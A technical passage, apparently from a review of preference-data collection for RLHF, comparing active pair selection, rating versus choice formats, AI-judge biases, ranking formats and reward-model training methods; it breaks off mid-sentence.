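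The formula is exact only for fixed features, but a neural network's features change as it trains. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says researchers have not fully studied how well such approximations work for deep reward models. It also describes methods that choose the annotator as well as the pair, since annotators differ in reliability. For simpler settings, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the problem, while earlier bounds mostly covered the worst case.

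Reported savings vary widely, partly because studies use different baselines. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favor pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Their method matched or beat datasets built without active selection while using as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favors pairs with a small gap between the scores implied by a DPO-trained model. Reward models trained on the selected 10% of the data beat those trained on all of it in over 67.5% of cases. Because the datasets were already labeled, this result shows a saving in training data but not how many labels a new project would save.

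The strongest contrary evidence comes from online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps generating new responses to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random selection at the same number of labels, using AI judges and reward models as labelers and training models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection did not consistently improve the win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. In one harmlessness test with Gemma-2B, random selection lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left them almost unchanged.

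They tested only one selection method, which chose prompts on which the language model was uncertain, then the pairs with the *largest* implied score gap. The information formula gives these pairs a low value when the gap is large enough to make the result nearly certain. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this method but much weaker evidence against selecting pairs by information. Developers should still include random pairs as a baseline at the same labeling budget, since random selection is easy and can already provide variety.

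### Choosing dissimilar responses

A simpler approach picks pairs before any training, based only on how different the responses are. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) runs each response through a language model without the prompt and averages the last layer's activations to get an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

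Researchers sorted the human-labeled pairs in HH-RLHF by similarity and trained language models with DPO on the less similar half, the more similar half or a random half. Measured by the average margin on test pairs, training on the less similar half saved 28% to 65% of the labels compared with the random half. Models trained on the less similar half also had the highest win rate in all six tests judged by GPT-4. For Llama-2-7B on helpfulness, the win rate was 80%, compared with 76% for the random half. Each test used only 100 prompts and had a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the consistent direction across tests is more convincing than any single difference. The label savings apply only to margins, and a larger average margin does not always mean that more pairs are ranked correctly.

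The saving may come from cleaner labels. When GPT-4 relabeled 200 pairs from each group, it agreed with the original human label least often on pairs of similar responses. This could be because people make more mistakes on these pairs, or because neither response is clearly better.

The most dissimilar pair was not always the best. In a second dataset, Reddit posts with three responses each and labels based on users' votes, Zhang and colleagues also tried splitting the responses into two clusters and pairing the responses nearest the two centers. For Llama-2-7B, this gave a margin of 3.65, compared with 3.28 for the most dissimilar pair, 3.18 for a random pair and 2.85 for the most similar pair. This fits the peak in the information formula, although embedding distance also reflects differences in topic and wording unrelated to the preference.

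### Adaptive sampling with a limited workload

To rank a fixed set of responses, a model can give each one its own score, without using features. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes the difference between two items as a vector with 1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 everywhere else. This vector has the same norm for every pair, so the size of the information depends only on $p(1-p)$, and a comparison is most informative when both responses are equally likely to be preferred.

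*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) uses this rule in a method modeled on Swiss chess tournaments. The first round pairs items at random. Later rounds pair items whose current scores give the highest $p(1-p)$, and the process stops when no informative pairs remain. In simulations with 100 items, the method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to match the true values better than the adaptive method did, so the adaptive method used about 86% fewer comparisons.

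The annotators were simulated, and they made no more errors on close pairs than the simulation's built-in randomness produced. The 100 items form only 4,950 different pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons covered each pair about three and a half times on average. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, and the features matter again for that task. The method also needs the results of each round before it can choose the next pairs, whereas a project can prepare random pairs in advance.

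### How performance grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the effect of adding comparisons without active selection. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split each prompt's responses into 300 separate pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, instead of people, to label the pairs and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

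The test of each trained model used 8,192 generated responses to each of 128 new prompts. The model picked the best of a varying number of these responses, and its score was the highest average gain in true reward. This gain rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 90% as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000, but takes ten times as many new labels.

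A simplified model explains this shape. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the labels can at most identify the best of these. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected best of $n$ responses is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. Training must also let the language model drift far enough from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted drift should grow with $\log M$, because too little drift wastes data and too much lets the model exploit errors in the reward model.

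Adding noise by drawing each label from Bradley-Terry probabilities changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the trend persisted. With the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95.1% of the variation in gains, compared with 99.2% without noise. $\log M$ fitted the noisy results marginally better, at 95.4%, so the exact curve remains uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. Noise may still increase the number of labels needed for the same gain. The noise in this test also mostly affected close comparisons and did not systematically favor features such as length.

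The theory assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about the pairs' rewards. Active selection violates that assumption. Aouad and colleagues leave the effect of active selection, and tests with human preferences, to future work.

### What training recovers when Bradley-Terry fails

All of these calculations assume that a single score per response can explain the preferences. No set of scores can reproduce preferences that form a cycle. For example, annotators might prefer A to the one-line D because A explains more, D to B because B repeats itself, and B to A because B looks more thorough, each time by 70% to 30%.

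Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that training then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. Apart from a constant, the loss is proportional to the average over compared pairs of

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{true preference probability} \,\|\, \text{predicted probability}\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Pairs that appear more often count for more in the average.

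The choice of pairs to label can therefore change the scores, even with unlimited data. If all three pairs in the cycle are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and D the same score. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and D and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the best fit ranks A first, B second and D last. It predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, although annotators prefer B 70% of the time. If preferences followed a Bradley-Terry model exactly, the choice of pairs would affect only how quickly the scores become accurate.

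In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry held and 6.6 points when it did not. In both cases, the scores approached those of the closest Bradley-Terry model, so more data could not remove the error that remains when Bradley-Terry does not hold. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that Bradley-Terry holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are generated independently. They warn that it may fail when one response is an edited version of the other, as in some synthetic preference data.

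They also show that accuracy depends on how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in later use, as well as on how far apart the scores are. They call this coverage connectivity. It is low if two reward models can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree about the responses they will later be used to score. When only the last layer is trained, the combination of features that the pairs cover least determines connectivity.

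To test this on real data, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and measured its accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs relabeled by another reward model. Training on HH-RLHF gave 74.0% accuracy. SHP, which consists of Reddit responses, gave 78.4%. Its margins were smaller than HH-RLHF's, but its connectivity to the test pairs was more than four times as high. UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2%, with larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity. It also had the advantage of training and test pairs from the same collection.

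## Rating single responses or choosing between two

The calculations so far treat each label as a choice between two responses. If annotators rate single responses instead, developers can train the reward model $r$ to predict the rating $s$ by minimizing the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

or compare the ratings of two responses to make a preference pair.

Rating responses on a fixed scale can show that two are equally good or that both are bad. But annotators use the scale differently. One might give a 6 to any competent answer, while another reserves it for exceptional ones. Asking annotators to choose between two responses avoids this problem, because each annotator holds both responses to the same standard.

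### What cancels in a choice

Suppose a rating is the sum of the response's quality, the annotator's personal offset and some other error. The offsets have a standard deviation of 1 across annotators, and the other error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If two annotators rate one response each, the difference between their ratings contains two offsets and two errors, so its variance is

$$1^2 + 1^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$$

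If one annotator rates both responses, their offset is the same in both ratings and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference falls to $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. When one response is a point better, it gets the higher rating 74% of the time if a different annotator rates each response and 92% of the time if one annotator rates both.

The advantage comes from having one person judge both responses, which a project can also do with ratings. A choice then gives less information than the two ratings, because it records which response made the better impression but not by how much. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, the choice carries $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the information in the difference between the ratings. The three designs in the table would estimate a small quality gap equally precisely.

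| Design | Pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same annotator rates both responses | 100 | 200 |
| Annotator chooses between the responses | 157 | 157 |
| Different annotators rate each response | 500 | 1,000 |

Choices need the fewest labels here, but ratings need the fewest pairs if the same annotator rates both responses. Needing fewer pairs matters when annotators spend most of their time reading. Ratings are also much more informative when one response is clearly better. If one response is two points ahead, almost everyone chooses it, so a choice carries only about 2% of the information in the rating difference.

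These figures assume a finely graded scale. Suppose instead that an annotator with no offset rates two responses, of quality 5.0 and 5.4, in whole numbers. The ratings would be equal 44% of the time, correctly ordered 44% of the time and reversed 12% of the time. With ties broken at random, the ratings would identify the better response 66% of the time, compared with 71% for a direct choice with the same errors.

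The example also assumes that annotators form the same impression of a response in both formats. Researchers have tested this by collecting ratings and choices for the same responses.

### Human annotators using both formats

In an early test, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) generated responses with Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They collected ratings of the responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between pairs, with "equal" allowed as an answer. They then checked whether the ratings of each pair implied the same result as the choice, and repeated the test with GPT-3.5-Turbo as an AI judge.

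| Result of the two formats | Human annotators, 500 pairs | AI judge, about 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats therefore disagreed in about 60% of cases, but in most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both formats produced a winner, the human annotators' answers matched about two-thirds of the time. Overall agreement was still weak, because the answers matched in about 40% of all cases, and two unrelated sets of human answers with the same shares of ties and wins would have matched in 33%.

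Ordinary disagreement between annotators may explain much of the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one annotator's choices and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between the human ratings and choices. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator.

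When ratings and choices disagreed, the two responses tended to be similar in quality. Annotators' explanations suggested that they weighed different aspects of the responses in each format, but it is unclear which format favors denser responses. According to the abstract, annotators rated denser responses higher but favored accuracy when choosing. In an example in the main text, annotators preferred the denser response when choosing but marked it down for its density when rating.

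The format also affected the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI judge's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Human evaluators compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. When the evaluators made choices, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of comparisons, the ratings-trained system 39.2% and the choice-trained system 45.1%. When they gave ratings, the two systems had similar gains over Alpaca, 5 points for the ratings-trained system and 4.3 for the choice-trained one. Using the same format for training and evaluation could therefore explain part of the choice-trained system's lead. The choice-trained system also learned from more labels, since five responses to a prompt give five ratings but ten pairs. The AI judge produced 24,600 ratings for \$150 and 46,500 choices for \$600.

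In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats. They took 720 pairs from HH-RLHF and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Each annotator rated 80 responses from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, each annotator also saw the same responses as 40 pairs and chose one response or "none" for each pair. Two annotators labeled each pair.

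| Answers compared | Same answer | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators' ratings | 54% | 14% |
| Two annotators' choices | 59% | 19% |
| One annotator's ratings and choices | 60% | 12% |

Choices gave more exact matches but also more direct contradictions. After correcting for chance, agreement was almost the same for both formats, so the study provides no evidence that people choose more consistently than they rate. The offset example predicts this result when each annotator rates both responses in a pair.

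Annotators disagreed with their own earlier answers in 40% of cases after switching formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different aspects of quality. However, annotators did not repeat the task in the same format, so some of these changes could be ordinary inconsistency over time. Only about a quarter of the pairs with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement in the two formats was 0.2. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain some of this difference.

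Combining all the labels barely changed overall agreement, but each format can still be used to check the other. Annotators chose the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute this imbalance to quality, rather than a bias towards whichever response came first, because the first responses also received higher ratings.

### Reward models trained on each format

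Agreement between annotators does not show which labels train a better reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared the formats on the same human-labeled prompts and responses. Annotators first rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better one, said how much better it was and explained why. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

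The strength of preference in the choices correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But a five-point scale leaves little room to distinguish two fairly good answers, and when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the combined choices still favored one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They trained some on ratings, to predict the helpfulness score, and others on choices between two responses, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known.

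| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, winner only | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices without strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings outperformed plain choices by 1.5 points, but weighting the choices by strength of preference reduced the gap to 0.3 points, which could easily be chance on a test of this size. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Training on both formats gave the best result, although plain choices did not improve the model already trained on ratings.

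The results may not apply to a project where different people provide quick ratings and quick choices, or where most pairs are close. Annotators rated the responses just before choosing, so they had already examined each one and may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The project also removed many of the hardest cases from the choice data by discarding 10% of tasks because annotators disagreed too much, and the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

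Converting one format into the other can also reduce the quality of the data. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues turned ratings into preference pairs and found that Bradley-Terry models trained on the pairs performed poorly. They suggest that annotators have different expectations when rating one response than when comparing two.

A reward model trained on ratings is easier to use for filtering data. Its scores usually stay between 0 and 4, the range of the training ratings, so a developer can keep every response that scores above 3. Models trained on choices between two responses have no fixed zero point, so a developer can't set a cut-off this way. The best of these models gave the test responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

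### AI judges and irrelevant features

Research on AI judges has found a larger difference between the formats. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied how easily an irrelevant feature, which the paper calls a distractor, changes a judgment. Four open Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, rated responses from 1 to 7 or chose between two, with a tie option.

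In one test, researchers recorded which of two chatbot responses each AI judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep its facts and errors. Averaged over the judges, each kind of rewrite flipped about 35% of direct choices between the two responses and 9% of results based on rating each response separately.

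A second test compared responses with and without a distractor, all of which followed all of the prompt's formatting instructions. The researchers told the AI judges to assess only whether the responses followed the instructions, so a tie was the correct answer. The judges tied the responses in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases when rating each one separately, and in 2.4% to 7.3% when choosing between two.

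Coarse scores may explain part of this robustness. Suppose an AI judge would score one response 5.3 and another 5.1 if it could use decimals, and a more assertive tone raises the second to 5.4. The judge's choice between the two flips, but its whole-number ratings are all 5 before and after the change. The judge is equally biased in both formats, but rounding hides the bias in the ratings. Rounding would also hide a real improvement of the same size. A judge that rated every response 6 would be useless for training, yet it would produce no flips in the first test and only ties in the second.

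Tripathi and colleagues describe each score as an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Such averages should rarely tie exactly. The high tie rates suggest that either the researchers rounded the scores or the judges put nearly all their probability on one rating, and in both cases the scores behaved like coarse ones.

A third test provides better evidence that ratings were more robust. The researchers compared responses that followed all three formatting instructions with ones that broke one, two or three, then made the worse responses more assertive. The larger judges' choices became much less accurate, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions, but their ratings remained about as accurate as before. A judge that rated everything 6 would have failed this test, so the coarseness of the ratings cannot explain the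 whole result. When rating, the larger judges detected broken instructions despite the assertive tone, but it is less clear whether they would detect subtler differences.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested whether AI judges give consistent answers when a judgment is repeated. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of responses to 29 tasks. Each judge chose between the responses in each pair 50 times and rated each response 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of choices differed from the judge's most common choice for that pair. This flip rate was at or near zero for more than a quarter of the tasks and above 20% for 28% of them.

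The average rating gap between the two responses was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan argues that choices can therefore create false certainty, because a judge picks a winner even when its own ratings differ little. But random variation between repeated ratings of the same response also accounted for 44.7% of the ratings' total variance, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If this noise is normally distributed, rating each response once would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time when the true gap is 0.36 points, ignoring rounding. The experiment supports repeating close judgments in either format, but it does not show that ratings are more reliable.

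It was also a small study of deliberately close pairs. Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses between trials, so some flips may come from position bias. The judges could also declare a tie, which makes the term "forced choice" inaccurate. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's output, reduced the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. All the AI judges in these two studies are older or small models, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

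### The cost of unknown thresholds

In theory, coarse ratings lose information even when nobody makes mistakes. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies users who agree on the order of a set of items but have different thresholds for approval. Each user gives a thumbs-up to every item that scores above their threshold. A user's ratings distinguish two items only if that threshold falls between their scores, and nobody knows the thresholds in advance.

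The first user divides the items into two groups, and each later user can split one of the existing groups. As the groups shrink, a new user's threshold becomes less likely to fall between two items that are still tied. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect order of $n$ items takes a number of users proportional to $n^2$. Sorting the same items pairwise takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons, because any user can order any pair.

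Sorting 100 responses by comparisons takes roughly 660 labels. If the rating thresholds follow the same distribution as the scores, ratings from 1,000 users leave about ten neighboring pairs unresolved, and ratings from 10,000 users leave about one. The expected number of users needed for a perfect order is infinite, because two scores can be arbitrarily close together.

More rating levels reduce the number of users needed. A seven-point scale has six thresholds, so it needs about one-sixth as many users as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers' algorithm also reduces the number of ratings each user gives. It first locates the user's threshold by binary search, then asks only about items near it, so each user gives on the order of $\log n$ ratings instead of rating all $n$ items. The task needs more users if their thresholds are concentrated away from the items' scores.

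Villemaud and colleagues assume that comparisons are always correct, even between nearly identical items. Human choices on such pairs are close to random, so the real advantage of comparisons is smaller than the theory predicts. Reward models also do not need a perfect order, and in the same theory, ratings require many more samples than comparisons only to settle the finest distinctions. On the order of $n \log n$ ratings are enough to place each item within a fixed average distance of its true rank, and the number of comparisons needed grows at the same rate.

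### When each format needs fewer labels

The number of labels also depends on how many responses a project has for each prompt. Suppose thumbs ratings follow the same logistic formula as choices, with one shared threshold in place of the second response. Every outcome is close to 50–50, so each label has an information value of $\tfrac14$. If annotators spread $N$ labels evenly over $n$ responses, the variance of an estimated score difference is

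$$\frac{8n}{N} \text{ with thumbs ratings}, \qquad \frac{4(n-1)}{N} \text{ with choices}$$

To compare two responses with the same precision, thumbs-up/down ratings need four times as many labels as choices, and this ratio approaches two as the number of responses grows. A choice requires reading two responses and a rating only one, so with many responses the two formats provide about the same precision for the same amount of reading. If annotators have different thresholds for a thumbs-up, ratings become less informative, and choices again provide more precision for the same reading.

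Finer ratings can reverse the result. In the offset example, suppose one annotator rates all $n$ responses on a finely graded scale. Matching the precision of those ratings takes about $1.57(n-1)$ choices, if the annotator's errors are independent each time. For two responses, choices need fewer labels. For three, the two formats need almost the same number, and for ten, 10 ratings are as precise as about 14 choices.

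Choices therefore need fewer labels when different people would rate the two responses, when the scale is coarse, or when a project has only two similar responses to each prompt. Ratings need fewer labels when the same annotators judge several responses on a fine scale, or when the responses differ widely in quality. These calculations use the same error per judgment for both formats. A project can check whether the errors are equal by having annotators repeat a sample of both tasks, which would also separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

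### Ratings first, comparisons later

A project can also use both formats. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) develops a method for finding the best $k$ items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, with a limited budget. At each step, the algorithm chooses either a thumbs rating of one item or a comparison between two.

They model the probability of each answer as

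$$P(\text{thumbs-up for } i) = \Phi\big(\beta_0(\theta_i - \theta_0)\big), \qquad P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \Phi\big(\beta_1(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the item's quality, $\theta_0$ the rating threshold and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The values of $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ describe how accurately people answer in each format, and each format has its own cost. The algorithm estimates how much every possible question would reduce the expected loss from choosing the wrong items, divides that by the question's cost and asks the one with the highest value.

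Ratings tend to be more useful than comparisons at the start. Most random pairs contain at least one item with no chance of being selected, and learning which of two poor items is worse does not help. A few ratings are enough to identify the likely contenders. Comparisons become more useful later, when the algorithm has to separate contenders of similar quality. Near the end of the budget, it switches to a simpler rule based only on whether the next answer would improve the final selection.

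Data from one format can also improve estimates based on the other. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to D, a later rating of B changes the estimates for all four items. When the formats are combined, however, an algorithm designed only to reduce uncertainty would request too many ratings. Ratings provide information about the average quality of the whole pool, which comparisons cannot do, but this average does not affect which items are best. Goldberger and Rudi avoid this problem by measuring each item against a threshold that rises and falls with the estimated quality of the pool.

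They report that the method outperforms the few existing alternatives in simulations. Its goal differs from that of reward modeling, though, because a reward model also needs labels on poor responses to recognize them when the language model produces them. The same sequence could still suit RLHF projects that generate many responses to each prompt. Annotators could first rate the responses quickly and then compare those with similar ratings.

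## Ranking several responses at once

Annotators who have read four responses can rank them all, mark the best and the worst, or pick only the best. Each of these formats implies several preference pairs, but those pairs give a reward model less information than the same number of separate comparisons would, because they all come from one person's reading of the same few responses.

### A ranking as a series of choices

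The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two responses. It assumes that the annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, the annotator picks a response with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score $r$. The probability of ranking $K$ responses in the order $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_K$ is therefore

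$$P(y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{e^{r(y_k)} + e^{r(y_{k+1})} + \cdots + e^{r(y_K)}}$$

Suppose the four explanations of the seasons have scores of 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for the one-line D and −1 for C, which is wrong. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the probability of the ranking A, B, D, C is

$$\frac{7.39}{11.48} \times \frac{2.72}{4.09} \times \frac{1}{1.37} = 0.64 \times 0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.31$$

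The same ranking with B and D swapped has a probability of 14%, and the reverse ranking has less than 0.1%. If all four scores were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of 4.2%. Developers train a reward model on rankings by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of each labeler's ranking.

The model also assumes that the other responses in the set don't affect how two responses compare. With these scores, A ranks above B 73% of the time whether or not C and D are present. But people may be influenced by the other responses. For example, B's length might make it seem more thorough when it appears next to D, which is only one line long.

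### Pairs and bits from four responses

The table compares what an annotator's answer provides in each format.

| Format | Responses to read | Preference pairs implied | Most bits possible | Worth in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Best and worst | 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| One comparison | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers (24 for a full ranking). An answer provides this many bits only if all of them are equally likely. With the scores above, a full ranking provides about 3.2 bits and a choice of the best about 1.4, and some of these bits come from the annotator's randomness.

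The last column measures information about the scores, as in the earlier section on information in a single pair. It assumes the Plackett-Luce model and four equally good responses. A choice among $m$ such responses provides information in proportion to $1 - 1/m$. A full ranking consists of choices among four, three and two responses, which gives

$$\tfrac34 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac{23}{12}$$

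A single comparison gives $\tfrac12$, so the ranking is worth about 3.8 comparisons, although it implies six pairs.

Marking the best and worst of four responses, a format called best-worst scaling, leaves out only the order of the middle two. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) uses this format with language models as the judges. Each text appears in eight sets of four, and its score is the fraction of those sets in which it was marked best minus the fraction in which it was marked worst. The worst text seemed easier to identify than the best, although the researchers think this was probably specific to their data.

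Picking only the best of four responses is a poor use of reading time unless the prompt is long. Reading the same four responses as two separate pairs would provide two comparisons' worth of information instead of 1.5. If we ignore decision time, best-of-four is more efficient only when the prompt takes longer to read than two responses. This is often the case in summarization, where the prompt is a whole article, which supports Ziegler and colleagues' reason for using the format.

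### Reading and deciding time

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people judging single words, which take almost no time to read. Participants either picked the most positive word in a list and labeled it positive or negative, or ranked the whole list and marked where the positive words ended. In the researchers' fitted model, picking from four words took an average of 6.5 seconds and ranking them took 17.3 seconds. Each additional word added 0.6 seconds to picking and 4.4 seconds to ranking.

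The study then used simulated annotators, based on human ratings of the words, to train a classifier to recognize positive words. Combining the number of questions with the measured times shows how long each format would take to reach 75% accuracy.

| Question | Questions needed | Seconds per question | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick and label one of four | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
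| Rank and label four | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed fewer than half as many questions as picking but took slightly longer overall. Ranking did better with longer lists. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that ranking provides the most information per second with ten words, the longest list they considered, while picking works best with three. These results depend on how long each question takes, and with different assumed times, picking from two words became the best option.

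Reading takes up much more of the time when annotators judge whole responses. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. Annotators' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Simply choosing between two long responses in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* took 419 seconds. If nearly all of that was reading, and ordering four responses takes no longer than ordering four words, ranking four responses would take about 14 minutes, twice as long as a single comparison, and provide almost four times as much information.

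This estimate favors ranking because annotators can see four words at a glance, but they have to remember or reread four long responses to order them.

### Reliability with more responses

Ranking's advantage also depends on annotators making no more errors with four responses than with two. No study of human annotators from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how reliability changes with the number of responses, so the evidence is indirect.

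In the word experiment, each participant answered both picking and ranking questions. After Martín-Urcelay and colleagues removed people who failed the attention checks, 83 participants remained for picking and 63 for ranking. More people failed the ranking checks, but a ranking can be wrong in more ways, so the difference doesn't show that any single pair in a ranking is less reliable.

An older experiment suggests that ranking every item can be noisier than marking only the best and worst. In *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers judged how positive product reviews were, in sets of four. In one version they picked the most positive and most negative reviews, and in another they dragged all four onto a vertical scale. The dragged answers varied more around the reviews' star ratings and included more outliers. But workers using the scale also had to judge how far apart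 the reviews were, so the extra noise may have come from that judgment or from the interface.

Han and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. They conclude that the method is too expensive for large projects and recommend rating each item with a slider instead.

### Why the implied pairs are not independent

Suppose an annotator misses the error in C and ranks the responses C, A, B, D. That one mistake makes three of the six implied pairs wrong. If three people had each compared C with a different response, and one of them had missed the error, only one pair would be wrong. Rankings do not necessarily contain more errors in total, but the errors come in clusters, so they average out more slowly.

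Some pairs in a ranking also involve no new judgment. An annotator who ranks A above B and B above D has to rank A above D, even if they would have chosen D in a direct comparison. Comparing four responses in six separate pairs can produce 64 patterns of answers, but only 24 of them form a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, from which a developer could infer that the annotator was inconsistent or that no single score fits the preferences. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so its consistency is not evidence that the annotator was reliable.

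All six pairs also share a prompt. From six pairs about the seasons, a reward model can learn that this annotator wants correct explanations of the seasons, but not whether the same person wants a short answer to a recipe request. Six comparisons on six different prompts would cover more kinds of request.

### How InstructGPT grouped its pairs

OpenAI had to deal with this dependence when it trained InstructGPT on human rankings of four to nine responses. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reward model's training data included 33,000 prompts. Splitting the rankings into pairs would give between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons, but only from those same prompts.

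In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. If developers shuffle all the pairs together, a single pass through the data can update the reward model on the same response eight separate times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses:

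$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma\big(r(y_i) - r(y_j)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ ranks above $y_j$, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. Each prompt now contributes to one update. The reward model also processes each response only once per pass through the data, instead of once for every pair that contains it.

The averaging gives each prompt equal weight. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. Equal weighting prevents a few prompts from dominating the training, but it gives longer rankings less influence than their information justifies. By the same calculation as in the table of formats, a ranking of nine equally good responses carries about as much information as 12 separate comparisons, and a ranking of four about as much as 3.8.

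### Fitting whole rankings or separate pairs

Developers can train on a ranking directly with the Plackett-Luce formula, or split it into pairs and use the Bradley-Terry loss, as OpenAI did. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods mathematically. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, and that the weights must be estimated from $n$ rankings.

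They proved that both methods approach the true weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

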